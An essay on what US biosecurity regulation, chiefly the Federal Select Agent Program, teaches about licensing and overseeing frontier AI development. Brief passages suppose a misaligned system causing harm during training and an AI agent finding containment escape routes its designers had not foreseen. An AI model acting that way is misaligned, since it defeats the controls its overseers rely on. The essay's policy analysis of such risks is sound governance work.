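# Lessons from biosecurity regulation for governing advanced AI

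## How dangerous biological research is regulated

Governments that want to regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must supervise a technology that few of their officials know well, that moves faster than rules usually do, and whose dangers nobody can forecast with much confidence. Some harm could arise while a company is still building a system. Biology has posed much the same problems for decades, because experiments that help scientists prevent a disease can also show how to make it worse. The United States responded in part with the Federal Select Agent Program, which registers and inspects laboratories that hold any of several dozen dangerous pathogens and toxins. Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) looked for lessons from this program in *Catching bugs*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

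They had good reason to pick this programme, because it reaches private laboratories and applies during research, while the other binding US rules on dangerous biology mostly depend on federal money. Their evidence came from published audits and papers and from interviews with three former officials of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. All three had worked with the programme as inspectors, and one now holds a senior post at a laboratory that it inspects. With only three interviewees, who are probably lenient towards their former employer, their verdicts need checking against the official record. The programme is also only one part of the American system, and its strengths and gaps are hard to see without the other parts.

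### Dual use, biosafety and biosecurity

Dual-use research has a beneficial purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause serious harm. For example, a team might study how a common bacterium becomes resistant to an antibiotic. Doctors could use the findings to choose a drug that still works, but someone else could use them to breed a strain that the antibiotic no longer treats. This risk exists even if the team is honest and careful, so regulators can't deal with it simply by keeping bad people out of laboratories.

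Biosafety means preventing accidents with biological agents, for example by opening a flu sample inside a ventilated cabinet so that no droplets reach the technician's face. Biosecurity means preventing theft and deliberate misuse, for example by locking the freezer and recording who opens it. The two usually support each other, but they can conflict. A clear label on the freezer helps a colleague clean up a spill, but it also helps a thief find the right shelf.

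The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) makes the same distinction in its definitions. Biosafety covers accidental exposure and release, while biosecurity covers theft, misuse and intentional release. The policy's definition of biosecurity also includes information, so a written method may need protection as much as a physical sample does.

### Four layers of rules

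The United States regulates dangerous biological research through four layers of rules that federal bodies have built up over the years, rather than through a single law. A laboratory may fall under all four layers or only one.

CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of biomedical research, publish guidance on containment, meaning the equipment, rooms and practices that keep microbes inside a laboratory. NIH also publishes Guidelines on recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces together and that can copy itself in a living cell. The Select Agent Program covers pathogens and toxins on a government list, known as select agents. The newest policy, from July 2026, covers federally funded research and is aimed mainly at dangerous gain-of-function research, which changes a biological agent in ways that make it more dangerous.

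| Layer, and its force | Who has to comply | What triggers the rule | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment guidance (advice) | Nobody, unless another rule or contract adopts it | Laboratory work with microbes or toxins | The laboratory, after assessing the risk | None of its own |
| NIH Guidelines (funding condition) | Institutions with NIH support for recombinant or synthetic DNA research | Use of recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA | A committee at the institution; NIH in some cases | Suspension or loss of grants, or a duty to get NIH approval first |
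| Select Agent Program (law) | Everyone, public or private, with a few exemptions | Possession, use or transfer of a listed agent | The health or agriculture department, after an FBI check | Loss of registration, fines, prison |
| July 2026 policy (funding condition) | Researchers and institutions that receive federal life-science money, and researchers who apply for it | The likely result of an experiment, or a foreign partner or location of concern | The funding agency, with advice from a federal review body in uncertain cases | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility |

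The triggers differ more than the table shows. Whether the Select Agent Program applies depends on which agents a lab holds, and whether the NIH Guidelines apply depends on the technique it uses. The July 2026 policy depends on what an experiment might produce, which is much harder to establish before the experiment is done.

### Law: the Select Agent Program

Only the Select Agent Program binds people whether or not they take government money. *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the health secretary to keep a list of agents and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health, and to review it at least every two years. The secretary must consider how an agent affects people, how contagious it is and whether drugs or vaccines work against it. The program's central rule, in the eCFR's *Registration and related security risk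 assessments*, is that nobody may "possess, use, or transfer" a select agent without a certificate of registration. The main exemptions are narrow. For instance, a hospital laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample doesn't need to register if it reports the find and then destroys the sample or transfers it as the regulations prescribe.

Two departments run the programme together. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, CDC's Division of Regulatory Science and Compliance, within the Department of Health and Human Services, handles agents that cause disease in people. A division of the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), within the Department of Agriculture, handles those that harm animals and plants. The two divisions share regulation of agents that threaten both people and livestock, but a laboratory applies to only one of them. The CDC division also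 issues import permits for infectious materials (CDC, 2026). The FBI checks the backgrounds of people who want access to the agents and takes over when a violation looks criminal.

The US Federal Select Agent Program covers 63 agents and toxins. In 2024 it had only 230 registered entities, including universities, companies and government laboratories, and 84 percent of them were registered with CDC. Inspectors made 196 visits that year, nearly one per entity on average, though some entities may have had several and others none.

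Violations can bring civil or criminal penalties. The statute allows civil fines of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation. Under federal criminal law, a person who knowingly holds a select agent without registration, or passes one to somebody they have reason to believe is unregistered, faces up to five years in prison. The maximum for possession is ten years for certain people, including fugitives, those with serious criminal convictions and members of terrorist organisations. Under a separate law on the smallpox virus, anyone who knowingly makes or holds it without the health secretary's authority faces at least 25 years.

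The law also keeps much of this system out of public view. In response to a freedom-of-information request, federal agencies may not release the national database of who holds what, or any registration document that would identify a holder or its location. That makes sense for biosecurity, since a public map of anthrax stocks would help thieves, but it also means that outsiders have to judge the programme largely from totals and audits.

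### Funding conditions: the NIH Guidelines and the July 2026 policy

A funding condition works like a clause in a contract. A university that accepts an NIH grant agrees to follow the NIH Guidelines and risks losing the grant if it breaks them. NIH can't order a company that has never asked it for money to follow them.

According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, an institution that receives NIH support for any such research must apply the NIH Guidelines to all of it, including projects that NIH doesn't fund. A university therefore can't avoid the Guidelines by funding a risky project with a private donation. If an institution fails to comply, NIH can suspend or end its awards for such research, or require projects to have NIH's prior approval.

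Most decisions are made locally by institutional biosafety committees, which each institution must set up to review experiments and check that the procedures, staff and facilities are adequate. NIH (2026) explains that under the current rules, a committee needs NIH's approval before it lowers the containment level for a project, and institutions must report significant accidents and violations within thirty days, or immediately when the exposure is more serious. Since June 2025, committees have also had to post the minutes of their meetings online, with sensitive passages removed, but the public can't look up which laboratories hold plague.

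Because the NIH Guidelines apply based on technique, they do not cover work with a natural pathogen that makes people very ill unless someone alters it or uses recombinant or synthetic DNA. Yet they cover many low-risk experiments with altered microbes. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), open until 19 October 2026, contained a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines and cover both natural and modified disease-causing agents, with lighter review for low-risk work. Compliance would still be a condition of NIH funding.

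The July 2026 policy also relies on federal funding, but it treats private projects differently. It forbids federal agencies to fund dangerous gain-of-function research at home or abroad. A university that receives federal life-science funds must also look for such research among its privately funded projects and report it every year, but the ban applies only to federal money. The U.S. Government strongly encourages institutions with no federal funding to follow equivalent procedures, and warns that failing to do so may count against them if they apply for funding later. It acknowledges in a footnote that stopping everyone in the country from doing this research would require further legislation.

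Agencies are to state in each funding award that compliance with the July 2026 policy is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money through false statements. If a researcher wrongly declares a project harmless, the university could therefore be sued as well as lose the grant.

These funding conditions are also easy to replace, because the executive branch can rewrite them without Congress. The July 2026 policy supersedes one from 2024, which had combined earlier policies from 2012, 2014 and 2017. For *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) held a two-day workshop in October 2024 to study how 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists who would have had to apply the 2024 policy understood it. Participants supported its aims but found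 the wording vague, and some said its unclear legal standing made things worse. They also feared that risky research would move to places with weaker oversight, because the policy covered only federally funded work. The workshop shows that specialists could read a funding condition closely and still not know how much force it had, but it can't show how common these views are because participants were chosen by invitation. President Trump rescinded the policy by executive order in May 2025, before most of them had to apply it.

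### Advice, and how it becomes binding

Guidance on containment comes from CDC's handbook *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. The handbook, first published in 1984, is the source of the biosafety levels, four grades of containment that rise with the hazard of the work. It describes itself as "an advisory document" and asks laboratories to assess the risk of each procedure, since no single book could anticipate every combination of microbe, method and room. It also acknowledges that some people may use it as a regulation anyway.

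Select agent inspectors work from checklists based on the biosafety handbook, Anderson-Samways and Acharya report, and CDC and APHIS can penalise a registered laboratory that falls short of them. The same guidance can therefore be advice in an unregistered company laboratory and close to law in a registered one. To tell whether a safety standard is voluntary, one has to check which other rules refer to it.

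### Work that only advice reaches

None of these four layers requires a start-up funded entirely by investors to follow the handbook when it alters a virus that causes mild illness. A university laboratory with NIH funding for such work would have to submit the same experiment to its biosafety committee. If the start-up wants to keep anthrax, it must register, pass the checks and admit inspectors like anybody else. But if it tries to make a virus that isn't on the select agent list spread more easily, only the handbook applies, and following it is voluntary.

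Criminal law gives limited protection against dangerous biological research. Possessing a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. This law applies to a would-be poisoner, but probably not to a sincere company with a reckless research plan, because genuine research counts as a peaceful purpose under the statute.

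Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider this the most serious gap in the American system because they expect the largest biological catastrophes to come from engineered pathogens that are not yet on any list. They say Canada handles such pathogens better because it requires a licence for potentially dangerous pathogen research, including work on newly engineered pathogens. The gap matters for AI too, because most leading AI systems are privately funded, and a government that relied on grant conditions would have little influence over the companies that build them.

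### What a regulator of AI would oversee

Those systems are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at their time. A model's developer is the company or other organisation that trains it. Training means running large amounts of data through the model on specialised computers until its internal numbers, called parameters, give useful results. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, to provide evidence for a safety decision. For example, testers might ask a model biology questions to find out whether it helps a beginner more than a textbook and a search engine would.

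An AI regulator would have to oversee how developers train and evaluate frontier models, and what they decide based on the results. It would also have to check how well developers protect the models' parameters from theft, and monitor what happens once people outside the company can use the models.

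## Why AI is compared with dual-use biology, and where the comparison fails

Writers on AI policy have compared AI to so many things that the Institute for Law & AI published a literature review of the comparisons, *AI is Like…*. Nuclear weapons are a popular one. According to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they differ from AI in ways that matter more than the similarities, because tens of firms and countries develop AI and governments would struggle to stop it spreading. The article points policymakers to other fields instead, including controls on biological weapons. Civilian research on pathogens seems an even closer match, since most of the people who do it want to prevent disease but their work can still be dangerous.

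The comparison with dual-use biology is about whether the ways governments oversee pathogen research would also work on companies that build frontier models, including models that have nothing to do with biology. It is easy to confuse this with the question of whether AI makes biology itself more dangerous. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* deals with that second question. GovAI, a research organisation, expects AI to bring more people into advanced biological work and so to increase the risk of laboratory accidents. It proposes, among other things, that people should have to show they meet biosafety standards before they get access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities. That proposal needs no analogy, because it is about real laboratories.

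### The argument from resemblance

Written out in full, the argument for learning from biology has five steps:

1. Biology has certain features, such as fast progress and few experts in government.
2. AI has those features too.
3. A regulatory design succeeded, or failed, in biology.
4. It succeeded or failed because of those features.
5. So the same design will succeed, or fail, for AI.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, because without it the first three could all be true and have no bearing on AI.

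The philosopher Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets has the same weakness. He reasoned that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but they give his conclusion little support because nobody had shown that moons or rotation make a planet habitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses Reid's argument to explain the philosopher Mary Hesse's distinction between horizontal and vertical relations. Horizontal relations are similarities between two things, such as the Earth and Mars both having moons. Vertical relations hold within one of them, such as a causal link on Earth between having a moon and supporting life. Hesse accepted an argument from analogy only if its vertical relations were causal and nobody had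 shown that the second case lacked the essential features of the first.

The argument about AI draws on two kinds of relation. A horizontal relation is a similarity between the two fields, such as the fact that biology and AI both move fast. A vertical relation is a causal link within one field, as when the list of dangerous pathogens fell behind because biology moves fast. Finding more similarities between the fields doesn't make up for a missing causal link.

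Judges reason this way when they decide how far a precedent reaches. In 1932 Britain's House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The maker owed a duty of care partly because the customer had no chance to examine the drink first. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. But the principle didn't help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. The courts grouped the lift with the bottle, even though it looks more like the crane, because the reason for the original ruling applied to both.

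Hesse's demand for a causal link may be too strict in general, but regulators of AI can't rely on correlation instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a strong correlation can also support an argument from analogy. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the electricity he produced in his laboratory, and correctly predicted that lightning would also be attracted to pointed metal rods. He relied on the length of his list, not on a known cause. But Franklin could test his prediction with an experiment, while a government can't easily try out a licensing system on an industry and then undo it. A correlation also needs many cases, and the Select Agent Program is a single programme in one country. With so few cases, regulators can only tell whether its results would recur elsewhere by working out what caused them.

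### The missing causal claim

Even careful authors tend not to explain why a regulation worked. Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that the success of the Select Agent Program's registration process "implies that an AI licensing regime could indeed work". Their evidence of success is the number of registrations that officials have suspended or revoked, and the approval of all three of their interviewees. Neither piece of evidence shows why registration worked. One working example is enough to show that a government can license research, but we need that explanation to conclude that licensing would make AI safer.

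Registration may work partly because, as a former inspector said in an interview, few institutions want to do research with select agents. If that is the reason, it might not work as well for AI, where companies compete to build the most capable models. But registration may instead work because inspectors see a laboratory before it starts, an arrangement an AI regulator could copy. The published record doesn't settle which explanation is right.

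The same problem affects lessons from failure. Since 2010, several expert reviews have asked the Select Agent Program to consider basing its rules more on the risk of each case, but the programme has largely kept its fixed list and checklists. The reason remains very unclear, according to the paper, which suggests that inspectors may lack the skills or that officials may fear liability if they assess a risk wrongly. An interviewee blamed the COVID-19 pandemic for pushing the idea aside. The programme's experience therefore doesn't show that risk assessment is too hard when the science is uncertain. If fear of liability was the main obstacle, legislators could remove it for an AI regulator by writing the right protection into law, even if the science remained uncertain.

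Elsewhere the paper does give a causal argument. It says that a checklist handles engineered pathogens badly because even experts disagree about whether a pathogen that doesn't exist yet would be dangerous, so a yes-or-no question has no reliable answer. Readers can test whether this applies to AI by asking whether experts disagree in the same way about what a future model will be able to do.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya admit in an editorial note that some of their lessons for AI do not rest on evidence from the Select Agent Program. Some of these are proposals that AI experts already had reason to favour, such as licensing, for which the programme merely offers an interesting model. Others are general points about regulation that the pair came across during their research, such as the advantages of checklists. These proposals may still be right, but a reader who already supports licensing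 because of arguments about AI shouldn't count the biological example as a second, independent reason.

### How close the four shared features are

The paper claims only that biology shares four difficulties with AI "to some extent": few government experts, risks that are hard to forecast, harm during research, and fast progress. The extent varies a great deal.

Scarce expertise is the weakest of the four parallels. Most select agent inspectors have advanced degrees in relevant subjects, and most of the laboratory staff interviewed by government auditors thought the inspectors knew enough. The paper suggests in a footnote that regulators may find it easier to recruit from the life sciences, because public money pays for much of the research, the government runs important institutes itself, and salaries in the field are probably closer to those of regulators. We can therefore learn from the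 Select Agent Program mainly what a regulator can do when it has experts, and much less about how an AI regulator would cope without them.

Frontier AI models are closer to engineered viruses than to known pathogens in how hard they are to predict. Scientists know fairly well what anthrax does and how to contain it. They know far less about what an engineered virus would do, and in 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, concluded that nobody could predict how a virus would behave from its genome reliably enough for regulation. Similarly, AI developers can't be sure what a new model will be able to do until they have trained and tested it. This weakens the comparison with biosecurity, because the Select Agent Program earned its good reputation on known pathogens, the part of biology that resembles AI least.

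The comparison is closer for harm during research. One interviewee explained that with cars or financial products, the finished product is the source of danger. With select agents, the danger is in a component that researchers must handle from the start, so rules that applied only to the finished product would come too late. Anderson-Samways and Acharya note that someone could similarly steal or leak a dangerous AI model before its developer releases it. In 2023 they also described a possibility they considered more speculative, that a misaligned system, one with aims its developers didn't intend, could cause harm while still in training. But a vial of anthrax is dangerous on the day it arrives, whereas a model becomes dangerous, if at all, during training. An AI regulator would therefore have to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need protection, a question that barely comes up with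 a pathogen already on the select agent list.

Both fields also move faster than legislation. A list of pathogens goes out of date mostly because it lacks new dangers, while the old entries remain as dangerous as before. An AI rule can also go out of date because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from a smaller model. *AI Biorisk*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, gave an early example: in late 2023 the French company Mistral released a model that matched GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model, on standard tests and was about a quarter of its size. A rule that applied only to models above a certain size could have covered GPT-3.5 and missed Mistral's model.

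### Differences that make AI harder to regulate

The most basic difference is that a pathogen is a physical thing. Someone who steals a vial has to keep the contents alive, grow more and avoid becoming infected, all of which take skill and equipment. Someone who steals a model's parameters can copy them at almost no cost and run them on suitable computers straight away.

Research on AI and biology suggests how much protection the physical work provides. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews studies of uplift, which is how much using an AI model increases a person's ability to do a harmful task. In one study, novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biosecurity tasks as novices with only the internet. But in a randomised study of 153 people, access to language models from mid-2025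 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. The two results can't be compared directly, and one later analysis contends that researchers overstate the barrier of hands-on skill. Still, this evidence suggests that laboratory work holds people back even when they have good advice. Regulators of pathogens benefit from that barrier automatically, but regulators of AI models have no equivalent barrier against copying.

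Another difference is the range of possible harm. Manheim (2024), in *Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk*, points out that pathogens attack the bodies of their hosts, which change little and which scientists have studied intensively. AI could cause harm through computer systems, infrastructure, the economy or politics, as well as through people's bodies. A biosafety officer can ask how a microbe might get out of a room and into someone's lungs, but no equally short question covers the ways a general-purpose model could cause harm. Restrictions on a general-purpose model are also more disruptive, since a rule meant to stop it from helping with one crime may also prevent much ordinary work.

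AI systems can also act on their own. An AI agent is a model that can use software tools or machines to carry out a task in many steps. Chan and colleagues describe a system called BioMARS, in which AI agents write laboratory instructions, turn them into commands for a two-armed robot and grow cells about as well as people do by hand. Pathogens also spread and mutate without instructions, but a virus can't look for a way around a lock or put laboratory equipment to a new use. Containment rules for microbes are designed around known escape routes, such as the air, a needle or a waste bag. People designing containment for an AI agent also have to consider that it might find a route they hadn't thought of.

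Frontier AI developers are privately funded, so grant conditions mostly do not apply to them. Their staff also have less personal reason to be careful than biologists do. Manheim says that people who work with pathogens generally accept safety rules because the rules protect them personally. A technician who is careless with plague is likely to be among the first to fall ill. An engineer who skips a safety test on a model usually faces no such danger, so an AI regulator can rely less on self-protection and needs stronger outside checks.

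### Differences that make AI easier to regulate

A regulator of frontier AI would have far fewer organisations to watch than select agent regulators do. A 2023 study by Smith and colleagues, cited by Anderson-Samways and Acharya, counted 276 entities registered for select agents. There were 230 in 2024, still far more than the number of companies that train frontier models. A small regulator could get to know each AI company well and concentrate on a few very large projects, while select agent inspectors have to divide their time between many laboratories doing different kinds of work.

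This advantage applies only to the frontier. Chan and colleagues report that an analysis found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, and that most of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Regulating all of those tools would be much harder than running the Select Agent Program.

The ease of copying also helps regulators, who can test exact copies of a model many times in parallel without exposing testers to infection. Biologists studying how a virus spreads may have to infect animals, and the experiment may create the hazard they are worried about. If a company keeps its model on its own computers, it can also withdraw the model from every user at once, whereas nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread. The company loses this option if it publishes the model's parameters, because it can't delete other people's copies.

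On balance, AI is easier to regulate than biology while a few companies keep the most dangerous models on their own computers, but harder once other people have copies. This is one reason why a single overall verdict on which is harder to regulate isn't very useful.

### The case against the comparison

Manheim argues that the differences between the two fields are much more compelling than the similarities. Besides the wider range of harm, he points to the institutions around biology. Countries have banned biological weapons by treaty, and health services have enormous budgets that they can redirect to a pandemic. Doctors and laboratories must report certain diseases and know whom to tell, and there are established rules for handling pathogens. When he wrote in May 2024, he found nothing comparable for AI: no clear idea of what counts as an incident, no body to receive reports and no safety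 standards that developers had to follow.

The newsletter Hyperdimensional raises an objection about enforcement. It describes software as a form of knowledge, which governments can't easily stop from spreading. Legitimate companies may obey a rule about dangerous models, but someone planning an attack will not, and could use or modify a model that is freely available online. To prevent that, a government would have to remove models and scientific data from the internet. Hyperdimensional therefore recommends controlling physical equipment, such as DNA synthesis machines and automated laboratories. In early 2024 it also expressed doubt that language models helped would-be attackers much beyond what the internet already offered, but later results on computer-based tasks have weakened that argument. The case for physical controls has held up better, because the laboratory work still seems to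 be a barrier.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that nuclear comparisons inflate expectations and distract from practical rules for particular sectors. A critic could make the same objection to the biological comparison.

Together these objections make a strong case against the comparison. Pathogen rules benefit greatly from the circumstances in which they operate: the hazard is physical, the people who handle it want to stay healthy, and doctors and vaccines can limit the harm if something escapes. Without these circumstances, the same rules might achieve very little. A sceptic can also argue that the comparison is unnecessary, because if a lesson from biology needs facts about AI to support it, we could start with those facts.

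Some of the differences Manheim identifies reflect what governments had done by 2024, not the technologies themselves. A lack of standards and reporting duties is a reason to create them. Biology was once in a similar position, since the US had no nationwide rules on the use of select agents before the select agent programme existed. Legislation can't remove the differences in the range of harm, but these don't count equally against every regulatory design. AI can damage a power grid as well as a person, which is a serious problem for a checklist of known hazards but hardly matters for a rule that employees must be able to report accidents without losing their jobs. Manheim concedes that the differences are a reason for caution but are not enough on their own to rule out similar approaches.

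Biosecurity regulation is worth studying because its record contains mistakes that are hard to foresee from theory alone. For example, few people designing a regulator from scratch would guess that officials might prefer a checklist because it protects them from blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an analogy may aim only to show that an idea is worth investigating, without making it probable. The comparison with biology can at least identify such ideas for AI, but it is useful only if someone then investigates them.

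A recent proposal shows how to borrow from biology without assuming that data behave like microbes. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts pathogen data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels", with tighter controls at each level. The name echoes the biosafety levels for laboratories, but the paper states that the two systems are otherwise unrelated. It supports controls on virus data with evidence from AI models. For example, a protein model called ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. The paper also identifies which of its assumptions need more testing.

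### A test for each design

Social scientists face the same problem when they ask whether a policy that worked in one place will work in another. In *Knowing what we are talking about*, Cartwright (2013) argues that success in the first place is evidence for success in the second only if the policy can play the same causal role there and the other conditions it needs to work, which she calls support factors, are also present.

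A World Bank blog post on a book by Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie gives an example. A randomised experiment in Tennessee found that children in smaller classes became better readers. When California made its classes smaller, the policy didn't work, because California didn't have enough spare rooms or qualified teachers for the extra classes, as Tennessee's schools did. A long list of similarities between American schoolchildren would not have revealed the problem. Cartwright and Hardie consider overall similarity the wrong thing to look for, and too strict a requirement, since two places can differ in many ways that don't affect the policy.

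How a policy is described matters when it is copied elsewhere. A nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu taught mothers how to feed their children better, and malnutrition fell significantly. A similar project in Bangladesh had little success because mothers-in-law were in charge of handing out the food there. Describing the Indian approach as teaching whoever decides what the children eat, rather than teaching mothers, would have made it a better guide for other places.

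It is therefore useful to ask why a regulatory design from biology worked or failed, and whether that reason holds for AI. For example, laboratories must check their stocks of select agents. A check can reveal a theft because a stolen vial is missing from the freezer. Counting models wouldn't reveal a theft in this way, because someone who copies a model leaves the original in place. A better version of the rule for AI would require records that show when someone has taken a model, perhaps by logging every attempt to open or move its parameters.

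## Licences for research and development

A licence requires a company to satisfy an official before it starts, whereas most regulation lets the company act until an official finds fault with it. Most licences apply where a product or service reaches the public. A restaurant, for example, needs one to serve meals but not to test recipes. Anderson-Samways and Acharya point out that licences for research are rare, and the Select Agent Program is one of the exceptions. Its record is therefore useful evidence on whether a government could license the development of frontier models as well as their sale.

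### Why the licence covers possession

The American rules were originally narrower. Morse's *Pathogen Security* (2015) describes a regulation, proposed in 1996, that required a laboratory to register with the CDC only if it sent or received select agents. A researcher who kept an old stock of anthrax and never sent it to anyone was not covered. Congress had insisted that the agents remain available for legitimate research and education.

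Congress closed that gap after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. In 2002 it passed two laws, one for agents that threaten people and one for agents that threaten animals and plants. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 legal review, identifies these laws as the basis of the present programme. The rules now cover possession and use as well as transfer, because a select agent can infect someone or be stolen without being sent anywhere.

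### Registration step by step

A laboratory applies for a certificate on a form that lists the agents it wants to hold, the people who will have access to them, the rooms it will use, and the work it plans to do. The certificate covers only what is on the form. A university with a certificate for plague can't start work on Ebola, or move its plague work into a new room, until officials approve an amendment. The Federal Select Agent Program approved 960 such amendments in 2024, about four for each registered organisation, and more than half changed the description of work already under way.

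The organisation must name a responsible official, who answers for its compliance and requests access for each member of staff. According to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, the applicant then fills in a form and supplies two fingerprint cards, and an FBI unit checks their records for anything that bars them by law, such as a serious criminal conviction. The FBI also checks the organisation itself, unless it is a government agency or an accredited public university. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people, most commonly because they were in the country unlawfully.

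A records check can only reveal past conduct that left a record. The rules therefore add continuing checks on staff who work with the most dangerous select agents, known as Tier 1. According to *Trimming tiers*, these staff must report changes in their own or their colleagues' lives that might affect whether the person concerned should still have access. About half of all registered organisations hold a Tier 1 agent.

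The laboratory must also write three plans. The security plan is based on an assessment of the site and covers matters like stock records and access for cleaners and repair workers. For Tier 1 agents, it must include at least three physical barriers, and guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes unless the barriers would delay an intruder for longer. The biosafety plan deals with accidental infection, and the incident response plan sets out what staff should do when something goes wrong.

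Officials then inspect the laboratory. It may acquire the agents only after it has passed the inspection and received a certificate. The laboratory must renew its registration at least every three years, with another full inspection, and inspectors make at least one shorter visit in between, often without warning.

If inspectors find serious faults, the laboratory can agree to a supervised plan of corrections. Otherwise it has 30 days to fix them or risk losing its registration. The programme can revoke a registration or suspend all or part of it. Partial suspension means that one unsafe suite doesn't close a whole institute. A laboratory that loses its registration must immediately stop using the agents concerned.

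### What the suspensions and revocations show

The Federal Select Agent Program suspended or revoked ten registrations from 2003 through 2016, according to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, who take the number from a federal audit. That is about 0.7 a year, or roughly one registered organisation in 420 each year, if the register stayed near the 300 or so organisations they report for 2016. They call the proportion reasonably high, but they compare fourteen years of penalties with a single year's register. More recent figures are similar to the annual rate. The programme revoked one company's registration in 2023 and none in 2024, and it suspended none in either year.

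The rate could be low because laboratories obeyed the rules for fear of losing their registration, or because inspectors missed most of the violations. We also can't tell how much harm the programme prevented in the ten cases, because nobody knows what those laboratories would have done next. One of the three former officials interviewed for *Catching bugs* said that every maximum-containment laboratory where she knew of serious problems had been shut down. That is mildly reassuring about what the regulator does once it knows of a problem.

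The programme prefers to cite outcomes as evidence. It reports that since 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has not killed any laboratory workers or made anyone in the general public ill. This is a good record, but there is nothing to compare it with, and deaths might have been very rare in such a small field even without licences.

An accidental release can be as small as a spill outside a safety cabinet or a scratch from an infected animal. According to release reports, 69 people at registered organisations needed medical monitoring or treatment after a release in 2024, compared with 876 at unregistered organisations. Many of the 876 work in places such as hospital laboratories, where a technician may open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and learn only later that it contained a select agent. Because the two groups do different work, the figures can't measure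 the effect of registration, but they suggest it might help because a registered laboratory knows what it is handling and has prepared for it.

That preparation fails when the laboratory is wrong about what a sample contains. In May 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories, at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, had accidentally shipped live anthrax 575 times since 2004. The shipments went to 194 laboratories and contractors around the world, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The rules on possession, use and transfer were in force throughout.

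This was not the only case in which scientists treated a pathogen as harmless after failing to kill it. The programme counted ten such incidents from 2003 through 2015, and GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found eleven more. The true total is unknown, partly because the programme's reporting forms didn't require laboratories to identify incidents of this kind. A regulator that relies on such an incomplete record will tend to overestimate how well its licence prevents accidents.

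### Restricted experiments

Even with registration, a few kinds of experiment need separate approval. Most involve making a select agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, or making DNA that carries the genes for an exceptionally lethal toxin. In practice, only botulinum toxin is lethal enough to count.

*Review of Restricted Experiment Requests, Division of Select Agents and Toxins* (Smith, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2023) analyses the 113 requests that laboratories sent to CDC's part of the programme from 2014 to 2021. All four authors worked for the office that decided on the requests. Of the 113 requests, 93 turned out not to need approval. The office approved 12 of the other 20 and refused 8.

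Reviewers asked each laboratory what its purpose and safety precautions were, whether other drugs would still treat the disease, and whether it could use a safer method. A committee of government specialists then advised the director, who could skip consulting it if it had already considered a similar case. Permission belongs to one laboratory and one lead scientist, and they cannot transfer it.

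These refusals are better evidence than the suspensions, because each one stopped an experiment that somebody wanted to do. Anderson-Samways and Acharya reasonably treat them as a sign that the rule has a real effect, though it is unclear how large. All eight refusals concerned drug resistance, and the office could not know whether any of those experiments would have led to an accident or an attack. The scientists may also have found another way to answer the same questions.

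The 20 requests came from nine organisations, about 3 percent of those registered with CDC. The office saw no violations of this rule during the study. It had referred four for possible penalties between 2003 and 2013. Smith and colleagues credit better training and guidance for the change. They may be right, but an undeclared experiment is also the kind of violation inspectors are least likely to notice.

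The results were also predictable. The office approved all 11 requests that involved botulinum genes and refused 8 of the 9 that involved drug resistance. Reviewers allowed the ninth, a study of monkeypox samples that already resisted a new drug, because few other treatments existed. A short list of this kind lets officials decide most cases by precedent and focus on the unusual ones. A licence for AI developers could work the same way, permitting ordinary training but requiring separate approval for a few activities, such as testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards switched off.

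### What registration costs researchers

The clearest drawback is delay. In 2023 the programme had fifteen pending applications for new registrations and approved none. The next year it approved seven, including one it had received in 2019. Applicants may cause part of the wait themselves, for example by taking time to finish a building, and the published figures don't separate this from official delay. A senior official at a registered laboratory told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that one of her scientists expected to wait a year.

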